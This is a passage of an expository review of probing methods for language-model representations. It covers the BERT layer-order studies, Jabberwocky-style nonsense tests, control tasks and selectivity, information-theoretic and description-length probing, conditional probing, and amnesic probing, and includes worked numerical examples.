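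A second paper, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019), used edge probing to locate the information. Older language software often worked as a pipeline that tagged parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, then found named entities, semantic roles and coreference, each step building on the last. The paper computed two summary numbers for each task.

For the first measure, the probe receives a weighted sum of all the layers and learns the weights $s^{(\ell)}$ along with its other parameters. The "centre of gravity" is the average layer number under these weights, $\sum_\ell \ell\, s^{(\ell)}$.

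For the second, they trained a series of probes. The probe $P^{(\ell)}$ may use layers 0 to $\ell$, so the gain from adding layer $\ell$ is $\Delta^{(\ell)} = \text{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \text{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)})$. The "expected layer" weights each layer number by its gain:

$$E_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell}\Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

In BERT-large, which has 24 layers, the expected layer was between 3 and 4 for parts of speech and between 9 and 10 for coreference, with parsing, named entities and semantic roles in between. The centres of gravity were deeper in the network and much closer together, between about layers 12 and 16. Tenney and his co-authors concluded that BERT represents the steps of the pipeline in the expected order.

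Tenney and colleagues also traced single sentences and found exceptions. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", the probes identified "toronto" as what he smoked by layer 2 or 3, but their entity label for it changed from a place to an organisation, the team, only between layers 3 and 7. Information from a late stage of the pipeline was readable before an earlier stage had finished, so the researchers claimed the order only as an average.

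### Does the layer order hold up?

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the published numbers with statistical tests. The order of the eight tasks in the pipeline correlated very strongly with their expected layers (0.933) but only weakly with their centres of gravity (0.319, p = 0.44). The claim that BERT rediscovers the pipeline therefore depends on the expected layer, which they argued is hard to interpret.

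Suppose a probe scores 80 with layer 0 alone, 90 once it has layer 1, and 91 only when it also has layer 24. The expected layer is

$$\frac{1 \times 10 + 24 \times 1}{11} = 3.1,$$

although ten of the eleven points came from layer 1. A small late gain can move the number a long way. In the actual results, the largest single gain fell within the first four layers for every task, and in the first layer for six of the eight. The "deep" tasks differ mainly in having their remaining gains spread more evenly over the later layers. Niu and colleagues thought the data equally consistent with syntax and meaning running in parallel through the whole network. Some gains were even negative, although a probe with an extra layer has strictly more information, so the scores partly reflect how well each probe happened to train.

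They also re-examined a related claim by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), who had run the ten tasks of Conneau and colleagues on each layer of BERT-base and reported surface information in the lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. The two surface tasks, sentence length and word content, did peak at layers 3 and 4. But the syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic tasks all peaked at layers 6 to 9. Kendall's τ between the claimed order and the best layers was 0.596 for all ten tasks and 0.269 without the surface tasks. The best layer can also depend on a tiny difference, as with the tense of the main verb, where layers 6 and 11 were 0.3 points apart.

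This second result depends on how the tasks are labeled, however. Jawahar's group had counted tense, subject number and object number as semantic, and Niu and colleagues agreed with a reviewer that these are arguably grammatical. If we count these three tasks as syntactic, the two remaining semantic tasks peak at layers 9 and 12. That looks more like the original claim, though two tasks are very little evidence.

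Niu's group also built a probe that learns attention weights over both layers and token positions. It again separated surface tasks from the rest, but not syntax from meaning, and the layer it weighted most heavily varied between sentences and between training runs. The group justified treating these weights as measures of importance partly by citing Serrano and Smith, whose experiments had found attention a poor guide to importance in many models. The group's reanalysis of the earlier numbers is stronger evidence than its probe.

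Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, had already found a confound in the expected layer. Some tasks involve words that are far apart, and these tend to need more layers whatever the task. When they compared examples of similar length in BERT-base, dependency labels had a lower expected layer than named entities in every length band. But if all the dependencies in a data set span nine or more tokens and all the entities span three to five, the order reverses. By varying the mix of lengths, they could obtain 196 different rankings of seven tasks. That is a small share of the 5,040 possible rankings, so the task still makes a difference, but a ranking from one data set depends as much on its sentences as on BERT.

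Surface properties tend to be easiest to read in BERT's lower layers, and tasks that need more context tend to gain more from the higher ones, but the evidence does not support dividing BERT into stages. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim, 2020), a study of Dutch, found that even the information for part-of-speech tagging alone is spread over different parts of the network. The layer at which a probe's score rises also shows only where information becomes easy for the probe to read, and the model may compute or need that information at a different layer.

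### Nonsense words with intact grammar

Word meaning is another possible confound, including for the structural probe. In "She eats the cake", a probe could link "eats" to "cake" because people eat cakes, without any information about the sentence's structure. This shortcut usually gives the right answer on ordinary text.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed word meaning as a cue by testing probes on sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They took test sentences from an English collection with hand-made parse trees. Wherever they could, they replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words that look English and have the right endings. For example, "She eats the cake" might become "She blonks the smeeth", which has the same function words, word order and correct parse tree.

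They trained two probes, the structural probe and the perceptron probe, on normal sentences from the same collection, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The perceptron probe has the same form as the structural probe, but it is trained to produce correct trees instead of correct distances. They tested the probes on both versions of the test sentences. A probe that relied only on grammar should have scored the same on both versions.

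Every score fell, and with the perceptron probe the share of correct links dropped by an average of 15.4 percentage points across the three models. The structural probe's score was the correlation between predicted and true distances, which was compared with a baseline that ignores the words and gives each sentence the most common tree for its length.

| Model | Lead over the baseline, normal sentences | Lead over the baseline, nonsense sentences |
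|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.078 | 0.037 |
| RoBERTa | 0.074 | 0.017 |

GPT-2 scored 0.580, which was below the baseline and slightly below the score for linking each word to the next (0.584). The models that beat the baseline did so by small margins, which shows that a probe can score almost as high on this measure using only the usual shape of English syntax trees.

The drop shows that probes trained on ordinary text rely partly on cues that the invented words remove. It does not show how much grammar the models encode, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell made no claim about that. A probe trained on nonsense, where it could not rely on meaning, might have found the grammar, but they did not have enough invented words to try this. The models may also have represented the invented words poorly, because those words were not in their training data and had to be built from unfamiliar fragments. In that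 case, some of the drop has nothing to do with meaning.

On nonsense sentences, BERT with the perceptron probe still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline that combined static word vectors with each word's position. Word meanings can hardly explain that lead. BERT must get it from endings, function words and their arrangement, which linguists would regard as grammatical evidence.

### Why "BERT parses sentences" does not follow

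These studies showed that a linear probe can recover much of a sentence's grammatical structure from ELMo and BERT, which were trained only on text, without parse trees. Probes recover less accurate trees from untrained networks and from word vectors without context.

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) propose a reason that linear probes often succeed. Parts of a transformer read the residual stream through fixed matrices, such as the one that turns the final vector into scores for each token. For such a matrix to extract a property in every context, the property must always lie along the same directions, where a linear probe can find it. To test this, they trained a small transformer on modular division with a non-linear network in place of the usual final matrix. In the run they describe, the model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same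 activations reached only about 20%. However, their theorem covers only properties that the model's own linear parts can extract. It doesn't guarantee that a property found by a probe is one of them, so it doesn't establish whether BERT uses the tree that Hewitt and Manning found.

The probe results fall short of the tree a parser produces in several ways. The distance probe leaves out the labels and directions of the links, which makes the problem much easier. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell calculate that a five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees without labels or directions, but more than a billion with directions and the 36 labels of a standard scheme. Even on the reduced task, the best BERT layer gets about one link in six wrong. Annotators also decide what counts as a correct tree. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* reports that in most languages, BERT and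 ELMo score higher on one widely used annotation scheme than on a variant of it. If BERT built trees of its own, they might match neither scheme.

Researchers separately studied two further doubts, whether the probe itself had learned the task and whether BERT uses the structure at all. They addressed the first with control tasks and information theory. On the second, none of the experiments described here changed an activation to see whether BERT's predictions changed. The first attempts to remove grammatical information from BERT came in 2020. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes it as unclear whether such probes detect abstract syntax or rely on simpler statistical cues.

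## What a probe's accuracy measures, from 2019

Suppose a probe tags 97% of words with the right part of speech. The probe may be reading the part of speech from the activations. It may instead have learned each word's tag from its labelled training examples, and use the activations only to identify the word. Or the labels may correlate with another property of the data set that is easier to decode. Accuracy alone does not distinguish these cases, and from 2019 researchers looked for measurements that would.

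### Random labels as a test of the probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed the first LSTM layer of ELMo, using about 40,000 newspaper sentences with 45 part-of-speech tags. For comparison, they created what they call a control task. They drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, with the same frequencies as in the real data, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. "Cat" might be tagged as a past-tense verb and "the" as a plural noun.

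ELMo cannot have learned these labels, because Hewitt and Liang invented them after it was trained. A probe can get them right only by identifying the word from its activation and memorising its label. Its score therefore can't exceed the share of words in the test data that also occur in its training data, plus some lucky guesses.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

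| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe's selectivity is 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0, and that of the network with 1,000 hidden units is 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5. The network has about 1.07 million weights and the linear probe about 46,000. The extra weights added 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so it would be rash to credit ELMo with the 0.1 points. Using a linear probe does not rule out memorising either, since it got 71.2% of the random tags right. The usual precaution is dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe's input and hidden layer during training, but with it the network's selectivity fell from 4.5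 to 4.1.

Selectivity alone does not determine which probe to use. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word that governs each word. In the control version, each word in the vocabulary always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A simple probe that multiplies the two words' activations through one matrix found 89.0% of the real links, with a selectivity of 6.6, while a network with a hidden layer found 92.3%, with a selectivity of −0.7. The network's lead on this task is large enough that ELMo may well store some of the structure non-linearly, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher might prefer the network for this reason.

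Low selectivity means that a probe could have reached a good score by memorising, but not that it did. To look for evidence that it did, Hewitt and Liang compared the errors of their linear and neural network probes for part of speech. The network probe often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural names. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. They suspect that the network probe picked up two separate cues, the plural-looking ending and the word's status as a name, and combined them into the plural-name label, although ELMo itself had not confused singular and plural names.

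### Two rankings of ELMo's layers

Several studies had found that part-of-speech probes are more accurate on ELMo's first LSTM layer than on its second, and had attributed the difference to the layers themselves. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with a linear probe and added the control task.

| Source of the activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM layer | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
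| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Probes on layer 1 have higher accuracy, but probes on layer 2 have higher selectivity. From layer 1 to layer 2, accuracy falls by 0.6 points on the real tags and by 6.0 points on the random tags, so selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, rises by 5.4 points. Almost all of this change comes from the random tags, where accuracy depends on how easily a probe can recognise the word. That is easier in layer 1, which is closer to the input.

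Knowing the word also makes its real tag much easier to guess. Layer 1 may be more accurate for this reason, rather than because it represents parts of speech better. But layer 2's higher selectivity isn't evidence that it represents them better either, because a layer can become more selective just by retaining less information about which word it is processing. The accompanying blog post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, says the result "merely reopens the question".

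### The argument from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, thought that the question itself was badly put. Researchers usually describe probing as finding out how much information activations contain about a property. Information theory has a standard measure of this. If $T$ is the tag and $R$ the activations, the mutual information is

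$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations and can make perfect use of them.

BERT computes its activations from the sentence $S$ and nothing else, so for someone who already knows $S$, the activations add nothing: $I(T;R \mid S) = 0$. The information in the pair $(S, R)$ can be split up in two ways,

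$$I(T;S) + I(T;R \mid S) \;=\; I(T;R) + I(T;S \mid R).$$

The left side is just $I(T;S)$. The last term on the right cannot be negative. Hence

$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S).$$

The activations cannot contain more information about the tag than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, then the activations determine the sentence, and the same argument in the opposite direction gives $I(T;S) \le I(T;R)$, so the two quantities are equal. This assumption is mild, because an exact coincidence is practically impossible in a space of hundreds of continuous dimensions.

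So BERT contains as much information about grammar as the text does, and we can know this without running an experiment. The argument doesn't depend on how BERT was trained, so it applies equally to a network with random weights or to a scheme that gives each sentence its own serial number.

Pimentel and colleagues concluded, contrary to Hewitt and Liang, that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however large. A probe's cross-entropy is never lower, on average, than the true remaining uncertainty, so the probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter one. On their view, it makes no difference whether the probe "found" the property or "learned" it. They also asked why memorising should count against a probe, when learning words one by one is a large part of learning a language. As for the names ending in "s", the network still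 made fewer errors overall than the linear probe.

Pimentel and colleagues trained deep probes on multilingual BERT in eleven languages and compared it with fastText, a set of static word vectors. In English, the uncertainty about a word's tag was 3.61 bits, which fell to 0.23 bits given BERT's activations and 0.39 given fastText's vectors. In Turkish, the uncertainty fell to 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. In theory, BERT's activations must contain at least as much information about the tag as fastText's vectors, because BERT's activation at a word determines the word, and the word determines its fastText vector. Yet BERT did worse in six of the eleven languages, because the probes, with limited training data, failed to extract some of that information. A real probe's score therefore always depends on how easy the information is to extract, even when the researcher wants to measure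 only the amount. The paper ends by calling for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020) had already proposed a definition a month earlier, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They measure how many bits Alice needs to send Bob the labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$ when both of them have the activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$. If the labels are easy to predict from the activations, her message can be short.

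In the version that they call the online code, Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe and a training procedure, and divide the data into blocks that end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$. With $K$ possible labels, Alice sends the first block without any compression, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label. Both then train the same probe on that block. Alice uses its predictions to compress the second block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total is

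$$L = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{S}\;\sum_{j=t_{b-1}+1}^{t_b} \big[-\log_2 q_b(y_j \mid x_j)\big],$$

where $q_b$ is the probe that Alice uses for block $b$, trained on all the earlier blocks. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits.

Suppose we encode 100 labels of four kinds in blocks that end at 10, 30 and 100. The first ten labels take 2 bits each, or 20 bits. If the probe trained on these ten gives each correct label in the next block a probability of 0.5, that block takes 20 × 1 = 20 bits. If the probe trained on the first thirty gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, the last block takes 70 × 0.152 = 10.6 bits, for a total of about 51. On another set of activations, the probe learns more slowly, with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.5, and the total is 20 + 40 + 70 = 130 bits. Trained on all 100 examples, the two probes might be equally accurate,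 and only the code length would distinguish them.

Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 is ELMo's word vectors before any context is added. Lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
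| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. A random tag depends only on the word, which is all that layer 0 contains, while a real tag sometimes depends on the sentence. But the random tags take far more bits to send, because the probe must be trained on each word before it can predict that word's label. Voita and Titov write that accuracy is wrong here, but it seems fairer to say that accuracy correctly measures the end result and leaves out how many bits it took to get there.

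The lengths were also more stable across random seeds. With one seed, accuracy was higher for layer 1 than for layer 2 (97.48% against 97.31%), and with another it was lower (97.38% against 97.48%), while the lengths clearly separated the two layers. A second way of computing the length includes the bits Alice needs to send the probe's weights, and prunes the probe as it trains. For layer 1, it reduced the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones. The two methods usually agreed, but on a coreference task the second gave a slightly shorter length for an untrained version of ELMo's layer 2 than for the trained one, while the online code gave a much longer length for the untrained version.

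### Usable information and conditional probing

An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the original, and nobody without the key would find the two equally useful. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) builds a theory on this difference by limiting what the reader can compute. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a family of probes, for instance all linear ones. The uncertainty that remains about a property $Y$, given activations $R$, is the lowest cross-entropy that any probe in the family can reach:

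$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V}\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[R](Y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid R).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this quantity is mutual information. With a restricted family of functions, processing can create usable information, as decryption does, so BERT's activations can contain more usable information than the raw sentence.

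In *Conditional probing* (2021), Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues used this theory to answer Pimentel's group. They accepted the proof and concluded that probing should not estimate mutual information. They treat a linear probe as a hypothesis about the form in which the network stores a property. The theory gives no reason to prefer one family of probes over another, so the researcher has to choose on other grounds.

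They also repaired the usual comparison with a baseline. Suppose that a word's identity settles its tag for nine words in ten and leaves a coin toss for the rest, so that a probe on word identity scores 95%. Suppose that some layer stores the tag of exactly those ambiguous words and nothing about the others. A probe on this layer gets the ambiguous tenth right and guesses at the rest, which might bring it to 37%. Subtracting the baseline gives −58 points, as if the layer were worthless, though it contains just what the baseline lacks. Conditional probing gives the probe the baseline $B$ and the activations together, and subtracts the score for the baseline alone:

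$$\text{Perf}([B; R]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0]).$$

In the example the probe with both inputs can reach 100%, and the result is +5 points.

Hewitt and colleagues re-examined the two layers, using ELMo's context-free word vectors as the baseline. The table shows their results next to the earlier ones. Their figures are in bits and come from a different collection of texts with 17 coarser tags, so only comparisons within each row are meaningful.

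| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear probe | 97.2% | 96.6% | Layer 1 |
| Selectivity | 26.0 | 31.4 | Layer 2 |
| Description length, thousands of bits | 96 | 115 | Layer 1 |
| Usable information minus the baseline's | 0.20 | 0.16 | Layer 1 |
| Usable information beyond the baseline | 0.22 | 0.20 | Layer 1 |

Accounting for the word itself shrinks layer 1's lead from 0.04 bits to 0.02. Hewitt and Liang were therefore right that easy access to words inflated the lead, but some of it remains, and selectivity is the only one of the five measures that reverses the order. Part-of-speech information had appeared to fade in RoBERTa's later layers, but conditional probing showed that the information that fades is mostly what the word vectors already supplied. The correction did not change the results for named entities and sentiment.

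### When each label comes from its own data set

None of these measures helps if the labels coincide with another property in the data. A short code or a selective linear probe may then reflect that property instead of the intended one.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) give an extreme case in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They asked whether Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer language model, has separate internal states for deductive reasoning (applying a rule), inductive reasoning (generalising from cases) and abductive reasoning (choosing the best explanation). They used 250 questions for each kind, taken from LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction. A linear probe reading the last token of the prompt at layer 32 told the three apart with 100% accuracy.

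But every deductive question came from LogiQA, which has long passages, and every inductive one was a science question from ARC. The αNLI questions offer two answers instead of four. A probe for the benchmark has the same labels as a probe for the reasoning mode, so it also scored 100%. The separation was still nearly perfect when Sahoo and colleagues kept only the two benchmarks with four answers, so the number of answers was not the only difference the probe could use.

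To try to remove the effects of format, they then fitted a regression that predicts each activation from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. They subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that format explains the entire separation.

This does not follow, because the benchmark and the label are the same variable. Regressing on the benchmark amounts to subtracting from each activation the average for its benchmark. Let $r_i$ be the remainder for question $i$, $\bar r$ the average of all remainders, $\bar r_k$ the average for class $k$, and $s_k$ the share of questions in that class. Take a linear probe with all weights at zero, which just predicts the class shares. The gradient of its loss with respect to the weights for class $k$ is

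$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial w_k} = s_k\,(\bar r - \bar r_k) = 0,$$

since all the averages are now zero. The loss is convex, so where the gradient vanishes no other linear probe can do better. (Sahoo's group used a regression with a penalty on large weights, which makes this approximate.) The result has to be chance, whatever made the original averages differ. If Qwen had three entirely separate reasoning mechanisms, one for each benchmark, the procedure would have erased them too.

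Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the step may remove genuine signal, and they leave to future work the obvious alternative of regressing out only the number of options and the length. Their other evidence is weak. They tried to steer the model from one mode to another on at most 15 questions, and 5 of 20 random directions did as well as the intended one. The study does show convincingly that questions chosen this way cannot separate reasoning mode from benchmark. The 100% accuracy should therefore not count as evidence for reasoning modes, though Qwen may still have them.

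Better data would include every mode in every format. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) come closer to this in *Structured but Silent*, which asks three yes-or-no questions about a user's request to a model: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether it changes anything in the world. The answers define eight classes. For half of the training data, they generated requests in sets of eight, one per class, all about the same scenario, and kept each set entirely within training or test data. They also trained classifiers on the text alone to test how well wording predicts the answers. On four models, linear probes got all three answers right for 92.5% to 94.8% of the test requests. The text classifiers did so for 83% to 86%, so most of the probes' accuracy could be achieved from the wording alone.

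Choo and colleagues then wrote 220 requests with misleading wording, such as a question about a report titled "Current Stock" that already states the number asked for. The probes' accuracy fell to between 58% and 62%, and the text classifiers' to between 36% and 39%. The probes used more than the cues available to the text classifiers, but still depended considerably on wording. One reason may be that the other half of the training data came from a corpus in which some classes are associated with particular benchmarks.

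### What a failed probe shows

Researchers also use probes to argue that information is missing. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) examines Cloe, a model that lost much of its performance on some benchmarks when it was converted to a compressed format. On 14,042 four-choice exam questions, a linear probe on the final layer predicted the right answer 43.76% of the time for the original model and 26.19% for Cloe. Guessing would give 25%. The paper cites this as evidence that the information is "substantially absent" from Cloe's activations. As a check, the probe was tested on a planted signal, which it recovered perfectly.

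The planted signal was linear, however, so the check shows only that the probe finds linear signals. For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers $a$ and $b$, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the label is "yes" when they are equal. The activation determines the label, and a probe that could multiply the two numbers would be right every time. But the "yes" cases are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the "no" cases are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and both pairs average (0, 0). By the gradient argument above, the best linear probe for this loss therefore gives every case a probability of 0.5, whatever the input.

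Trained networks represent some features in layouts more complex than a single direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* lists circles for days of the week and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, spirals for the numbers in additions, and concentric shells for word position in a GRU. Whether a linear probe succeeds on such a layout also depends on the label. If the seven days of the week lie in order on a circle in a plane, a linear probe can name the day, because a straight line can separate any one day from the other six. But it can't distinguish Monday, Wednesday and Friday from Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday, because no straight line separates those two groups.

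In the vocabulary of usable information, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies to exactly this situation, a property can have high total information and low usable information for a given family of probes. The result for Cloe supports a narrower claim than absence: hardly any information about the answers is linearly readable at the last layer. (Hardly any is not none. On this many questions, 1.19 points above chance is more than three standard errors.)

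*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses a stronger probe, inserting a small trained network before the model's own output matrix, and calls the gain in accuracy over the direct readout the "probe gap". A large gap is meant to show that information is present in a non-linear form. Hewitt and Liang's objection applies here too, because the added network may have learned the task by itself. The network would need its own control task before the gap could count as a finding about the model.

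### Predicting activations from features

A probe's accuracy also doesn't measure how much of the variance in the activations a property accounts for. Suppose an activation is $(10s, p)$, where $s$ and $p$ are independent and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Linear probes can predict both with 100% accuracy, although $s$ accounts for 100/101 of the variance and $p$ for 1/101.

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, measure this by turning the probe around. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts the activations from a list of known features of the input. Its error is the unexplained variance,

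$$UV = \frac{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \hat h_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $\hat h_i$ is the predicted activation and $\bar h$ the average one. They fit the regression with all features, leave out one group at a time, refit, and record how much the error rises. In the example, leaving out $s$ raises it from 0 to 0.99 and leaving out $p$ raises it to 0.01. Because all groups share one scale, their contributions can be compared. And if two groups overlap, leaving out one of them costs only what the other cannot replace, so the method also controls for correlated features.

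The first test of the encoding probe used wav2vec2, a model that processes recorded speech. Ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy at the best layer and the speech sound with 70.3%. But leaving the speech sounds out of the encoding probe raised its error more than leaving out the speaker did, so the feature that ordinary probes identified more accurately was not the one that mattered more for predicting the activations. The contrast was sharper in a version of the model fine-tuned to recognise speakers. Probes could still read speech sounds from its top layers with accuracy well above the baseline, yet these features contributed almost nothing to predicting the activations there.

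The second test addresses the old worry that grammar probes merely recognise words. Shen and colleagues predicted BERT's activations from fastText word vectors and grammatical features such as parts of speech, dependency labels and depth in the tree. Leaving out the grammatical features raised the error, though less than leaving out the word vectors did. They conclude that the activations reflect grammar beyond what the words explain. This conclusion depends on how well fastText describes the words, and a linear classifier could recover the part of speech from those vectors only 62.8% of the time. The grammatical features may therefore have helped partly by supplying facts about individual words that the vectors lacked.

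The size of a contribution also depends on how many numbers describe a feature. For wav2vec2, the words' contribution fell to about 57% of its former size when Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25. They therefore trusted comparisons of the same feature across models more than comparisons between features.

The encoding probe is still observational, as they stress. A property can explain a large share of the variance without having a large effect on the model's output. In the example, the output could still depend on $p$ alone.

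## Whether the model uses what a probe reads, from 2020

Belinkov points out that even a probe that reads exactly the intended property can't show that the model uses it, because the model's own task isn't used to train the probe. Before 2020, Giulianelli and colleagues had edited an LSTM's hidden states along a probe's weights and changed its choice of verbs. From 2020, other groups tried removing a property altogether, and soon found that these experiments have their own confounds.

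### Properties that the task did not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They chose the training pairs so that a given property, such as tense, was the same in every sentence and so could not help with the task. For tense, they kept only pairs whose main verbs are both in the past tense, which left 69,652 pairs for training. They built similar data sets with only singular subjects and only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the same number of ordinary pairs.

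The table gives the percentage accuracy of probes on one of these networks, an LSTM that averages its hidden states. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, ordinary pairs | Pretrained word vectors, property constant | Random word vectors, ordinary pairs | Random word vectors, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject singular or plural | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
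| Object singular or plural | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

It made almost no difference whether the property could have helped. Much of the score came from the word vectors, which other researchers had trained on a different task. Networks that started from random vectors scored about 10 to 20 points lower, but still above chance, and again about equally in both conditions. (The sorting by tense and number was automatic and agreed with the probing labels only 88% to 89% of the time, so the property was not perfectly constant.)

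An artificial task showed the same effect without this problem. The inputs were strings of the letters a and b, and one string "implied" another if both began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings, somewhere after the first letter. A probe could detect the c well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Shrinking the hidden state lowered the probe's accuracy but left task accuracy unchanged, so networks may keep irrelevant information because their hidden states are large enough to hold it.

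### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, looked at what happens to BERT's word predictions when a property is missing. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Subtract from every activation the part that lies along the classifier's weights. For a single weight vector $w$, this is $h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$, which makes $w \cdot h' = 0$ for every word.
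3. Train a new classifier on what is left, subtract its directions too, and repeat until a new classifier scores within one point of always guessing the commonest label.
4. Pass the edited activations to BERT's output layer and measure how often it predicts the right word.
5. Do the same after removing equally many random directions.

Step 5 is necessary because any large deletion will do some harm. Each round typically removes one direction per label, so deleting a property with many labels removes many of BERT-base's 768 directions. The table shows the results for the last layer, with the word to be predicted hidden from BERT, as in its training. All columns are percentages except the number of directions.

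| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions removed | Words right before | Words right, random removal | Words right, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 71.2 (11.4) | 820 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 78.3 (13.2) | 675 | 57.0 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 84.4 (31.8) | 240 | 57.0 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Type of named entity | 90.7 (86.1) | 95 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
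| Start of a phrase | 85.5 (59.3) | 35 | 57.7 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 (58.5) | 52 | 57.7 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

The probe beats guessing by 26 points on phrase starts and by only 5 on named entities. Yet removing the entity information lowers BERT's word accuracy by 9 points, while removing the phrase-start information lowers it by less than one. A probe's score is therefore a poor guide to how much the model depends on what the probe found. Belinkov contrasts this with the conclusion of Giulianelli's group that probes can identify features the model uses, but the two findings are compatible, because only some of the directions that probes find matter to the output.

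The first row of the table provides no evidence about dependency labels, because the procedure removed 820 directions from a space that has only 768. It therefore deleted everything, and so did the random control. Elazar and colleagues still include dependency labels among the properties BERT needs, based on a version of the experiment without the mask. In that version, the procedure removed 738 directions and accuracy fell from 94.1% to 7.1%, compared with 12.3% after random removal.

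The result for the 12 coarse tags is much stronger, and the errors make it more convincing. BERT's accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In the sentences that Elazar and colleagues inspected, "and" became "rotate" and "a" became "final". Of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT replaced 200 with nouns or verbs before the removal and 3,982 after it.

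They also checked whether the removal had taken out anything besides the tags, by giving the model each word's true tag and retraining the output layer. For the coarse tags, accuracy rose to 66.5%, which they took as a sign that the removal had been selective. But this is well above the original 57.0%, because the true tag of a hidden word is a strong clue that BERT never had. That clue could easily make up for other information lost in the removal.

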